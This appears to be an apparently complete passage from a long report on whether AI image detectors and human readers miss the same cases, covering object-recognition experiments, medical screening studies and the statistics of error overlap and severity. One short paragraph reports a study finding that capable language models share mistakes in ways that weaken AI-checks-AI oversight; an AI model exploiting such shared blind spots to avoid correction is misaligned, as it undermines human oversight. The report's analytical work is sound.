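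Newer designs might also behave more like people. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer learns which parts of the picture to combine, however far apart they are. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four transformers with one convolutional network on cue-conflict pictures. Measured by kappa, the transformers' mistakes were closer to people's than the convolutional network's were.

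That ranking reversed when Tuli and colleagues compared which wrong answers the networks and people gave. Kappa does not distinguish between a car mistaken for a truck and a car mistaken for a dog. Across all 240 possible confusions between the 16 categories, the convolutional network's errors were closer to people's. The researchers also trained both networks further on blurred, rotated and recoloured pictures. The convolutional network then relied more on shape, as people do, but its kappa with people fell, so relying more on shape does not always make a network's mistakes more like people's.

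### When networks became more accurate than people

By 2025, the web images used to train networks included blur, noise and other common distortions, so the older tests had become too easy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six more unusual distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers most of the object with small image patches. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose from 16 categories.

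The students were right 47 per cent of the time on average, and the best student 55 per cent. The best network reached 67.5 per cent. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, scored 54 per cent on a sample of the pictures.

A chart in the study shows kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks, although the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues interpret these values as evidence that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human. The objection that unequal accuracy limits kappa is weaker here, because a network as accurate as the best one could still reach a kappa of about 0.6 with an average student.

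The study did not measure how well people agree with each other, however, because only one person judged each picture. A kappa of 0.45 is higher than the 0.33 between two people on the cue-conflict pictures, and two students might not have exceeded 0.45 on these pictures. The kappas may also be too high. Li and colleagues describe comparing each network with the full list of human responses, which would mix lightly and heavily distorted pictures. Any two observers will tend to fail on the heavily distorted ones, so some of the agreement could just reflect the strength of the distortion.

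One result from the same study is relevant to the argument that people and machines fail together because an image contains too little information. One network recognised only 19 per cent of the pictures with the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the image in vertical lines. After training on other pictures distorted in the same way, it recognised 90 per cent. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information for the network to recognise most of them, although Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network used features that people do not.

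### Why networks make the same mistakes

Networks might fail on the same pictures because they learned from the same labels or because they share a design. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested both explanations on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. Online workers had produced three sets of labels covering every photograph, and 17 to 18 per cent of the labels in each set were wrong. The researchers trained networks using 13 methods on 40,000 photographs with these faulty labels and tested them on another 10,000.

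The networks were right 84.5 to 90 per cent of the time and the workers about 82 per cent, so accuracy was much better matched than in the 2020 experiments. The results for the simplest training method make it possible to calculate the overlap:

| Paired with the simplest network | Wrong on the same photograph | Expected by chance | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of human labels | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.5 |
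| Another network | 7.7% | 1.5% | 5.1 |

The kappa with the human labels is about 0.1, although it could be almost 0.9 at these accuracies. This is better evidence of a real difference between people and networks than the near-zero values on line drawings. But the workers also made different mistakes from one another, and some were probably careless clicks that no network would reproduce.

Liu and colleagues tested whether shared labels made the networks alike by training each network on one of the three sets of labels and scoring how often pairs of networks were right or wrong together. On their scale, 0.5 is roughly chance level. Networks scored between 0.46 and 0.49 with people and at least 0.59 with one another, including pairs trained on different labels. The conclusion held across three common types of network design.

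But the labels seem to matter a lot. Most of the scores between networks fall into two groups, one between about 0.6 and 0.7 and the other around 0.9 or higher. We would expect this pattern if the pairs in the higher group had trained on the same labels. Networks with different labels still learned from the same 40,000 photographs, so shared training images could explain the remaining similarity.

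Liu and colleagues also found that photographs people disagreed about or took a long time to label were harder for the networks too, but those for which the networks' predictions were uncertain were only slightly harder for people. A few photographs may be ambiguous for both people and networks, while networks also fail on many that people find clear.

This made people useful partners for the networks. When the simplest network was unsure, using a person's answer instead raised accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Using the best available second network's answer raised it to only 87 per cent, although that network could be more accurate than the person.

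### Shared failures in general-purpose models

Goel, Struber and colleagues report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that training them to follow instructions strengthens the trend. Their similarity measure depends on which answer each model gives, so two models that choose the same wrong option count as more alike than two that choose different wrong options.

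Part of such a trend could come from the questions, because the ones that better models still get wrong tend to be hard for all of them. Goel and colleagues consider this possibility, along with differences in design, but call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

A much smaller recent study in medicine also suggests that AI models make overlapping errors. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven commercial systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The systems passed only 21 per cent of the time, and all seven failed the same 11 cases.

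With pass rates that low, all seven systems would have failed about 6 of the 32 cases even if their failures were independent. Pairs of systems got the same verdict 74.4 per cent of the time, against 66.8 per cent expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.23). The overlap is therefore larger than expected by chance but far from complete.

The systems often made the same mistakes. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of them chose the same wrong option. A patient who asks a second chatbot to check the first may therefore get the same mistake again.

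ClinEdge cannot show how often this happens in ordinary practice because Sharma and colleagues included only cases with a feature they expected to cause errors. They may also sell evaluations based on the cases they have kept private. They tested each system once per case, although some systems gave different answers on different days. A failure could also mean a poor treatment plan rather than a missed finding. No doctors took the same test, so the 11 shared failures do not show whether experts would have failed too.

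### What carries over to expert detection

Networks of different designs make similar errors on both altered and ordinary pictures, which is probably the most useful result for hospitals. It is consistent with Cino and colleagues' finding that all five of their networks got the same 823 skin images wrong. A hospital should not assume that a second detector will catch what the first one misses, particularly if both learned from the same images.

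The low overlap between people and networks is harder to apply to radiologists. In the 2020 experiments, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, which gave them almost no time to move their eyes. They could not search it as a radiologist searches a lung, so the experiments could not measure search errors or show which mistakes a longer look would have corrected.

The observers were not medical experts, although most people have lifelong practice at recognising everyday objects such as dogs and chairs. Radiologists have a narrower skill, learned from particular kinds of images, and they often supply the labels used to train detectors. Those shared labels might make their mistakes more alike, but Liu and colleagues' networks also learned from human labels and did not show the same pattern of mistakes as humans.

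The altered pictures also differ from clinical images. Researchers designed many of them to be unlike anything in the networks' training data, whereas a hospital normally uses a detector on the kind of scan it was trained to read. ResNet-50 was right on only 18 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures, which would be far too inaccurate for clinical use, and its kappa with humans was 0.07. The retinal and brain-scan detectors described earlier had much higher kappas with a human reader, from 0.26 to 0.35.

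Choosing among 16 categories also differs from deciding whether a tumour is present. Someone who calls a cat a dog has still noticed an animal, so the mistake is closer to a wrong diagnosis than to a miss. Because every picture contains an object, observers have no reason to hold back an uncertain answer, whereas radiologists do when cancer is rare. Researchers can, however, adjust a detector's operating threshold to match the readers' miss rate, which avoids the unequal accuracies that make the object-recognition results hard to interpret.

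## Whether the missed findings are equally serious

Every statistic so far gives each missed case the same weight, even though one missed tumour may kill a patient while another would never have harmed her. Suppose a radiologist and a detector each miss 10 of 100 cancers, and 9 of those 10 are the same. Their miss rates are equal and kappa is 0.89. But if the radiologist's other miss is a slow-growing tumour of 5 millimetres and the detector's is an aggressive one of 4 centimetres, the detector has probably done more harm.

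In this report, severity means how much harm missing a finding could do to the patient. Studies rarely follow patients long enough to observe that harm, so they use a substitute, such as disease grade, tumour size and type, or a doctor's opinion of how urgently the finding needed action.

### Three ways to compare severity

Researchers can calculate the miss rate within each severity grade, which is the risk that a patient with a finding of that grade goes undetected. They can also calculate the share of misses that were severe. If the grades form an ordered scale, they can count how many steps each verdict was below the true grade.

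The miss rate within each grade and the severe share of the misses can rank a detector and a reader in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Missed by the reader | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80 minor findings | 40 (50%) | 4 (5%) |
| 20 severe findings | 4 (20%) | 2 (10%) |
| Severe share of all misses | 4 of 44 (9%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Patients with severe or minor findings are better off with the detector than with the reader. Yet a third of the detector's misses are severe, compared with about a tenth of the reader's, because the detector catches nearly all the minor findings. A detector whose misses are "worse on average" may therefore be safer for everyone. This reversal cannot happen if the detector and the reader miss the same number of cases in the same set, since the one with more severe misses then also has the larger share of severe misses.

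### Diabetic eye disease in Thailand

The same reversal occurred in Thailand's national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a detector developed at Google on 25,326 retinal photographs from the programme. Thirteen local graders (ophthalmologists, nurses and a technician) graded the photographs from their own regions. For disease that called for a referral (moderate retinopathy or worse), the detector's sensitivity was 0.97 and the graders' was 0.74. The detector's specificity was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.98.

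An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), gives the counts for each grade. A miss here is a photograph that the grader or the detector graded as showing no or only mild disease.

| True grade | Photographs | Missed by graders | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2,481 | 729 (29.4%) | 72 (2.9%) |
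| Severe | 204 | 17 (8.3%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Proliferative | 398 | 56 (14.1%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| All three | 3,083 | 802 (26.0%) | 92 (3.0%) |

The detector missed disease less often than the graders did at every grade of severity. The graders missed moderate disease ten times as often as the detector, but proliferative disease, the most advanced grade, only about three times as often. Proliferative disease therefore made up a larger share of the detector's misses (20 per cent) than of the graders' (7 per cent).

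The proliferative cases the detector missed may be less serious than their grade suggests. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report that most of them showed inactive fibrous tissue or scars from earlier laser treatment, though a few had new blood vessels that were hard to see. An eye doctor has presumably already seen a patient with laser scars, so missing that eye is less dangerous than missing one with new, fragile vessels.

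But the published miss rates are probably too low. A panel of retinal specialists settled the disagreements between the detector and the graders, but checked only a sample of the photographs on which the detector and graders agreed, so a photograph usually counted as healthy if both had missed the disease. When the researchers used the sample to correct for this, the detector's miss rate for moderate or worse disease rose from 3 to 14 per cent, and the graders' from 27 to 39 per cent. They did not break the correction down by severity, so the number of eyes with proliferative disease that both missed is unknown.

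### Why weighted kappa does not single out under-grading

When grades are ordered, studies often report a weighted kappa, which penalises larger errors more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total observed penalty / total penalty expected by chance)

In the usual quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two grades. Grading proliferative disease as healthy is an error of three steps on the Thai scale, so it counts nine times as much as an error of one step. Grading a healthy eye as proliferative carries the same penalty, even though it leads to an unnecessary appointment, while missing the disease may leave the patient blind.

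The Thai counts show how much this can hide:

| | Graders | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs graded too low | 982 | 192 |
| Photographs graded too high | 436 | 1,502 |
| Total penalty for grading too low | 1,742 | 396 |
| Total penalty for grading too high | 781 | 1,790 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The two kappas are fairly close, although the graders' penalty for under-grading was more than four times the detector's. Over-grading accounts for 82 per cent of the detector's total penalty. If the detector's grades and the reference grades were swapped, kappa would still be 0.85, but the detector would have graded 1,502 photographs too low.

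Researchers who care most about missed disease can set a larger penalty for under-grading before they see the results, or separately report how many steps too low the grades were. Averages and totals may still rank the detector and the graders differently. On the photographs each missed, the detector's grades were an average of 1.4 steps too low and the graders' were 1.2, but the detector's misses totaled 130 steps and the graders' 931.

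### Chest X-rays in Denmark

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a detector's misses can be more serious than radiologists' misses. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the detector's output, reviewed chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. They judged 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable", meaning that they showed an abnormality not on a preset list of unimportant ones. The original radiology reports had treated 158 of the 1,231 as unremarkable. The researchers set a commercial detector's threshold so that it also missed 158, so both had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent.

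One chest radiologist then graded every missed X-ray. He could look at the patient's earlier X-rays but did not know whether the detector or the report had missed the finding. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) defines his three grades. A miss was critical if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if he would have expected some other action, and insignificant if he would have mentioned the finding but expected no action.

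| Severity of the miss | Detector | Radiology reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 | 0.11 |
| Total | 158 | 158 | |

The detector's misses were more severe on average. About 17 per cent were critical, compared with 9 per cent of the misses in the reports. Because both missed the same number of X-rays from the same set, the detector also had a higher miss rate for critical findings.

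The p-values come from McNemar's test, so they can be used with the totals to work out the number of discordant cases and then the number of joint misses. If each X-ray had a single severity grade, the detector and the reports shared 9 to 11 critical misses, 14 or 15 significant ones and 18 to 21 insignificant ones. The total is 41 to 47 joint misses, about twice the 20 expected by chance.

The detector's misses overlapped most with the radiologists' misses for critical findings. The detector missed about 10 of the 14 X-rays with critical findings that the radiologists missed, but only about a fifth of the 100 with insignificant findings. At this threshold, it would have caught only 3 to 5 of the radiologists' critical misses, and it would have missed 16 to 18 other critical cases that they caught.

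#### How the threshold changes the result

A hospital would not let a detector clear X-rays without a radiologist if it missed 13 per cent of the abnormal ones, so Plesner and colleagues also examined more sensitive settings. The next table gives the number of X-rays missed at each setting, calculated from the sensitivity, and an upper limit on critical misses, based on either that number or the published ceiling of 1.1 per cent.

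| Detector's sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays missed | Critical misses as a share of all 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | at most 1.0% |
| 98.0% | about 25 | at most 1.1% |
| 95.4% | about 57 | 1.1%, the same as the reports |
| 87.2% | 158 | 2.2% |

The X-ray that the detector missed at its most sensitive setting showed a barely visible rib fracture, which the radiology report had also missed. The detector cleared fewer of the unremarkable X-rays as its sensitivity increased, from 53 per cent at the 98 per cent setting to 25 per cent at the 99.9 per cent setting.

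At a sensitivity of 95.4 per cent, the detector missed as many critical X-rays as the reports did and about 100 fewer abnormal X-rays overall. About a quarter of its misses were critical, compared with 9 per cent of the reports', because it missed fewer non-critical abnormal X-rays. Comparing only the average severity of the misses would therefore wrongly suggest that the detector was more dangerous than the reports at this setting.

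Matching the detector's sensitivity to the radiologists' may have put the detector at a disadvantage. Radiologists do not report everything they see. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* quotes Plesner and colleagues' explanation that radiologists take the clinical context and earlier images into account, which the detector could not do. A radiologist might leave out an old scar that had not changed for years. If some of the 100 insignificant misses were deliberate omissions, the radiologists' real sensitivity was higher than 87.2 per cent. The researchers would then have set the detector's threshold too high, and it would have missed critical findings that a lower threshold would have caught.

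The severity grades are also uncertain. One radiologist assigned them without a second opinion, so we don't know how often another would agree. They describe what he would have done rather than what happened to the patient, and his definition of critical includes findings that the treating doctor might already have known about. The detector had 1.9 times as many critical misses as the reports, but there were few cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1.

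An earlier study by the same group, Plesner, Müller and colleagues' *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), used a very sensitive setting and got the opposite result. The detector flagged 616 of 617 critical X-rays, while the radiology reports identified 558 of 597. But the detector cleared only 28 per cent of normal X-rays. The researchers also used "critical" more broadly, applying it to more than half of the abnormal X-rays. The detector's one critical miss was a case of pneumonia with very subtle signs. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the radiology report had also classified that X-ray as normal.

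### Breast cancers

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 systematic review, covers seven studies and 447,676 mammography exams, but only three of them describe the cancers that the detector missed. Those three studies include 7, 13 and 212 missed cancers, and they tested versions of Transpara at three different thresholds.

The largest of these studies, from Norway, provides most of the evidence. The missed tumours tended to be smaller, with median diameters of 7 to 25 millimetres, compared with 9 to 30 for those the detector found. About 88 per cent of the missed cancers and 84 per cent of the detected ones were invasive, meaning they had grown beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the smallest study, all seven missed cancers were invasive.

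Of the 212 cancers the detector missed in the Norwegian data, 113 were interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening either. The detector missed 55 per cent of the interval cancers, some of which may not yet have been visible, but only 13 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found.

The review gives almost no information on grade, which indicates how abnormal the cancer cells look and how fast the tumour is likely to grow. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) does report the grade of the seven cancers its detector missed. One was grade 3, the most aggressive, compared with 6 of the 49 invasive cancers that the detector gave a high score. Radiologists had found all of these cancers at screening, so the study has no human misses to compare with the detector's.

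*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* does allow that comparison. It covers 143 cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram, and subtracting the cancers that the radiologists and the detector found leaves the following misses:

| | Cancers | Missed by radiologists | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ (not invasive) | 35 | 4 | 12 |
| Invasive | 108 | 39 | 35 |
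| All | 143 | 43 | 47 |
| Already spread nearby (regional stage) | 31 | 11 | 5 |

The detector missed slightly more cancers than the radiologists, but the radiologists' misses look more serious. About 91 per cent of the cancers they missed were invasive, compared with 74 per cent of those the detector missed. The radiologists also missed more than twice as many cancers that had spread nearby, though this difference was not statistically significant. Both missed the same 26 cancers, nearly twice the 14 expected by chance, so the differences in seriousness come from the 21 cancers that only the detector missed and the 17 that only the radiologists missed.

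Smaller studies disagree. In Sossavi and colleagues' staged double readings, the 8 cancers that the detector missed averaged 10 millimetres across, while the 15 that at least one radiologist missed averaged 16. Four of those 15 were HER2-positive, a type that tends to grow quickly without treatment, and none of the detector's 8 were. The detector's misses were also smaller in van Winkel and colleagues' sample. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists five cancers that a detector did not mark, and three had neither oestrogen receptors nor HER2, a combination that often means aggressive disease. Two of those three were grade 3.

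Together, the breast studies do not support a general claim that the cancers detectors miss are more dangerous than those radiologists miss. The Danish result may hold for chest X-rays in general, where radiologists have to weigh many kinds of findings against the patient's history, or only for the detector and threshold tested.

### Serious findings are not always easy to see

Conspicuity, or how visible a finding is to a reader, does not always match severity. A small, faint tumour may be more dangerous than a large, obvious lump.

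The difference between a finding's severity and its visibility matters when a miss is used as evidence of how a detector works. Radiologists often miss faint, early lesions, so a detector that misses one is making an error that experts also make. But a radiologist looking for broken bones will almost never miss a hip fracture whose two ends are clearly separated. A detector that misses such a fracture is probably relying on different features than the radiologist. The fracture's severity matters to the patient, but the miss is informative about the detector because the fracture is easy to see.

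Some of the most dangerous cancers are invisible at screening. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 Norwegian women whose cancer was found at a later screen. When the earlier mammogram had shown nothing, 30 per cent of the cancers were grade 3, compared with 14 per cent when it had shown an obvious finding. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, all 15 invasive cancers that reviewers could not see at the earlier screen were grade 2 or 3. A detector's misses might therefore be more severe than a radiologist's even if the detector overlooked nothing obvious.

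In Lång and colleagues' study, the visibility of the seven cancers did not always match their seriousness. Three radiologists who knew the pathology results judged six of the cancers clearly visible. Three of those six were tumours of 7 millimetres or less, of a type with an excellent prognosis, so missing them might have done little harm. The only cancer the radiologists could not see on the mammogram was 20 millimetres across. That woman's original radiologists had recalled her because of an enlarged lymph node.

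Hindsight probably made the other six look more obvious than they were, but the original radiologists found them without it. Lång and colleagues could not explain why the detector gave them low scores. These six misses are better evidence than the hidden 20-millimetre tumour that the detector processes images differently from radiologists, although that tumour may have been more dangerous.

People miss conspicuous findings too, as the gorilla experiment showed. In van Winkel and colleagues' sample, readers rated the human-missed cancers very visible in 26 per cent of readings, compared with 17 per cent for the detector-missed ones. A single obvious miss is therefore weak evidence that a detector works differently from people. The evidence is stronger if nearly all of several radiologists report the finding, working separately and without knowing where it is, and the detector still gives it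 a low score. The 3.7-centimetre breast cancer in Choi and colleagues' study might be such a case, but the study's two radiologists worked together and knew the woman's symptoms.

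## What overlap can show about how a model decides

A hospital that wants to know how many extra tumours a detector will find only needs to measure the overlap. It is harder to tell whether the detector analyses a mammogram the way a radiologist does, because overlap describes verdicts, not the mechanism (the features and processing steps) behind them. Geirhos and colleagues argued for a link between overlap and mechanism when they introduced error consistency.

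A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and a strategy is the algorithm that carries it out. Different strategies can carry out the same decision rule, as two sorting programs show. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the list which program produced it.

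The argument has four steps:

1. A strategy determines the answer to each input.
2. Two observers with the same strategy therefore give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.
3. If two observers fail on different inputs, their strategies must differ.
4. Different strategies can also give the same answers, so two observers who fail on the same inputs may still have different strategies.

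Consistent errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient.

Two programs can sort words in different ways and still make the same mistakes. Suppose both compare words by their computer character codes, which place every capital letter before every small one. Both will put "Zebra" before "apple", and they will make the same mistakes on every list because they share the faulty comparison.

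Geirhos and colleagues also mention the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation implies at least an indirect causal link. If a detector and a reader share more misses than chance predicts, something must connect those misses. It could be the way both process images, but it could also be the images themselves, the training labels or the reference standard. Geirhos and colleagues sometimes go further than their argument allows. They interpret a kappa above zero as "similar strategies", and because their networks had high kappas with one another, they suggest that all of them use fairly similar strategies. Under step 4 of their argument, the high kappas are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it.

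### High overlap without a shared mechanism

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from Guest and Martin. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways.

Visual illusions are an example closer to shared errors. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture of coiled patterns seems to turn. Researchers reproduced the illusion in a neural network. But *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network must have a different mechanism, because people need small eye movements or blinks to see the motion, and the network has neither.

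An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer a network's method from its accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline, with several open lines scattered around it as distractions. People were right about 88 per cent of the time and the network 99.95 per cent. People are thought to solve this task by following the line across the picture, but a network can do well without doing so. A second network, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels from pictures 256 pixels wide, still scored close to 90 per cent. The distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open outline.

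ResNet-50 seems to have used neither method. It scored close to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, which would make little difference to a person. But it did well on pictures with short distracting lines, where the patch network failed. So people and the two networks probably solved the same task in three different ways. The experiment compared accuracy rather than individual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about overlap.

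Bowers and colleagues describe a more direct test of a similarity score. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs that revealed the category, and a network trained on these photographs learned to rely on the patches instead of the objects. They then measured whether pictures that produced similar activity in the network also produced similar activity in recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. With the patches in certain places, the network scored as high as one trained on ordinary photographs. The score compared internal activity rather than missed cases, but the result shows that a network can get a high similarity score while relying on an irrelevant clue.

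AI detectors and human experts can miss the same cases even if they work in different ways. In medical studies, the most familiar reason is case difficulty, since both can miss the same faint tumours. Training labels and the reference standard can also create overlap, even for findings that are not faint.

#### Misses inherited from training labels

Many detectors learn from experts' labels. When a radiologist overlooks a nodule and labels the X-ray negative, training lowers the detector's score for similar images. The detector can learn to repeat the radiologists' misses if they follow a pattern visible in the images.

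Suppose the training set includes 1,000 X-rays with a nodule behind the heart and 1,000 with a nodule in open lung. Radiologists reported 300 of the nodules in the first group and 900 in the second. If nothing else in the images predicts which nodules they reported, a well-trained network will learn to score nodules behind the heart at about 0.3 and those in open lung at about 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it will miss the first group and find the second.

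Here is how the network and a typical radiologist would then do on 200 new cases:

| | Cases | Missed by the radiologist | Missed by the detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the heart | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| In open lung | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 100 | 70 |

We would expect 40 joint misses by chance, so the overlap ratio is 1.75, and kappa is 0.6. But the nodules behind the heart may not be hard for the network to detect. If it gives X-rays without nodules a score of 0.01, a threshold of 0.2 would catch every nodule in the example without flagging those X-rays. In that case, the network can distinguish these nodules from healthy tissue but has learned that radiologists usually don't report them.

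The same network finds the 10 nodules in open lung that the radiologist overlooked. Nothing in the image predicted these lapses, so the network could not learn to imitate them. This may be why the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on faulty human labels did not make the same mistakes as people.

Retraining could show how much of the overlap in missed cases comes from the labels. Researchers would train two copies of a network, one on radiologists' reports and the other on outcomes (biopsy results and any cancers that appeared during follow-up), using the same images, network design and training procedure. They would then test both copies on new cases, with thresholds set so that each missed the same number, and compare those misses with the misses of readers who had not supplied any of the labels.

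Suppose the test includes 200 cancers, and the reader and two copies of the model each miss 40. By chance alone, each copy would share 8 misses with the reader on average. If the copy trained on reports shares 24 and the copy trained on outcomes shares 14, the difference in labels accounts for 10 of the first copy's 16 shared misses above chance. The other 6 have some other cause, such as case difficulty. If both copies share 24 misses with the reader, labels inherited from the reports are probably not the cause of the overlap.

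This experiment would need more than biopsy results, because doctors mostly biopsy what somebody has flagged, and a cancer that everyone overlooked would still be labeled negative. Follow-up catches many of those cancers but also adds some that were not yet visible on the original image. Networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights can also miss different cases, so the researchers would need to train several networks on each type of label.

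#### Overlap created by the reference standard

Errors in the reference standard can create false misses that overlap perfectly. If a panel labels 100 patients as having cancer but 5 of them are healthy, a flawless reader and a flawless detector will both be recorded as missing those 5, and kappa will be 1.

The order of the cases can also make human readers' misses overlap. Geirhos and colleagues note that people may make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment, when they are tired, and recommend shuffling the order for each person. If every radiologist reads the same cases last, their misses will overlap more than they should, and a detector, which is unaffected by fatigue, will seem less similar to the radiologists than it is.

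### Low overlap despite a shared mechanism

Step 3 of the argument, which infers different strategies from different errors, is less safe than it looks. It follows logically from the first two steps, but those steps assume that a strategy gives the same answer every time, that both observers have the same information, and that both need the same amount of evidence before they flag a finding. All three assumptions often fail for radiologists and detectors.

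#### When readers disagree with themselves

A radiologist who reads the same mammograms again a month later will miss some different cancers, so no other reader's set of misses can fully match hers in both sessions. Researchers can measure how consistent she is by having her read the cases twice, far enough apart that she does not remember them.

Psychologists use a correction for attenuation to estimate how strongly two measurements would agree without this random variation:

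corrected agreement = cross-agreement / √(self-agreement of A × self-agreement of B)

Suppose two radiologists and a detector each miss 40 of 200 cancers. When either radiologist repeats the test, she misses 40 again, but only 20 are the same ones. About 8 would be the same by chance, so her agreement with herself, measured by kappa, is 0.375. The detector gives the same verdicts every time, so its kappa is 1. On average, the first radiologist shares 18 misses with the detector and 18 with the second radiologist.

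| | First radiologist and detector | First and second radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 18 | 18 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Self-agreements | 0.375 and 1 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Ceiling on kappa (square root of their product) | 0.61 | 0.375 |
| Corrected agreement | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The detector and the second radiologist have similar uncorrected kappas with the first radiologist, but the two radiologists come much closer to the maximum agreement their own inconsistency allows. Both radiologists have lapses that reduce their overlap with each other, whereas only the radiologist has lapses when the first radiologist is paired with the detector. A study that finds the detector's kappa within the range of its human pairs may therefore overstate the resemblance if the readers are inconsistent.

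The correction is only approximate for kappa, because it was designed for correlations. Kappa equals the correlation between two sets of hits and misses only when both parties miss the same number of cases, as they do here. If their miss rates differ, that difference limits how high kappa can go, and the correction does not remove this limit. In a small study, the corrected value can exceed 1. If the radiologist remembers some of the cases, her self-agreement will be too high and the correction too small.

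A corrected value below 1 does not prove that the mechanisms differ either. The detector either always misses a given cancer or never does, while the radiologist may miss some cancers a third of the time and others half the time. The corrected value could therefore be below 1 even if the detector always missed the cancers the radiologist found hardest.

Object-recognition studies rarely apply this correction. The kappa of 0.33 between two people in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict experiment is not corrected for each person's lapses, so people may agree more closely about which pictures are hard than this value reflects.

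#### When thresholds or information differ

Two copies of one network can have a low kappa if a hospital sets their thresholds differently. Suppose one copy misses 5 of 100 cancers and the other, with a much higher threshold, misses those 5 and another 25. Their mechanism is identical, but kappa is only 0.22, the highest value possible with those miss rates.

Low overlap can also mean that either the experts or the detector had more information, as the radiologists did in Choi and colleagues' study. A second radiologist who saw only the current mammograms might have missed some of the same cancers as the detector.

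The choice of cases can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Funke and colleagues re-examined, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. People's accuracy fell by an average of 0.71 between the smallest crop they could recognise and a slightly smaller one. Machines' accuracy fell by only 0.14 on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lack.

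But the earlier study used crops chosen to suit human abilities. Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, and its accuracy fell by 0.99 when these were reduced further. The network and people relied on different details, but accuracy dropped suddenly for both. Cancers chosen because radiologists missed them also reflect human limits, so a detector's results on those cancers alone cannot show whether its own misses follow a similar pattern.

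### Can behaviour reveal a mechanism?

Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers often read too much into strange machine failures. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support, so they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone adds that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how brain-like they are.

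He suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as a model of the eye's uneven sharpness, or give people machine limits. When neither works, they can adapt the task to each, as Funke and colleagues did with the crops. In a mammography study, researchers could hide older images and symptoms from the radiologists, and record how suspicious they are as well as their yes or no. A radiologist who thinks a mass is probably harmless and a detector that scores it just below the threshold have responded in much the same way, even if the radiologist recalls the woman to be safe.

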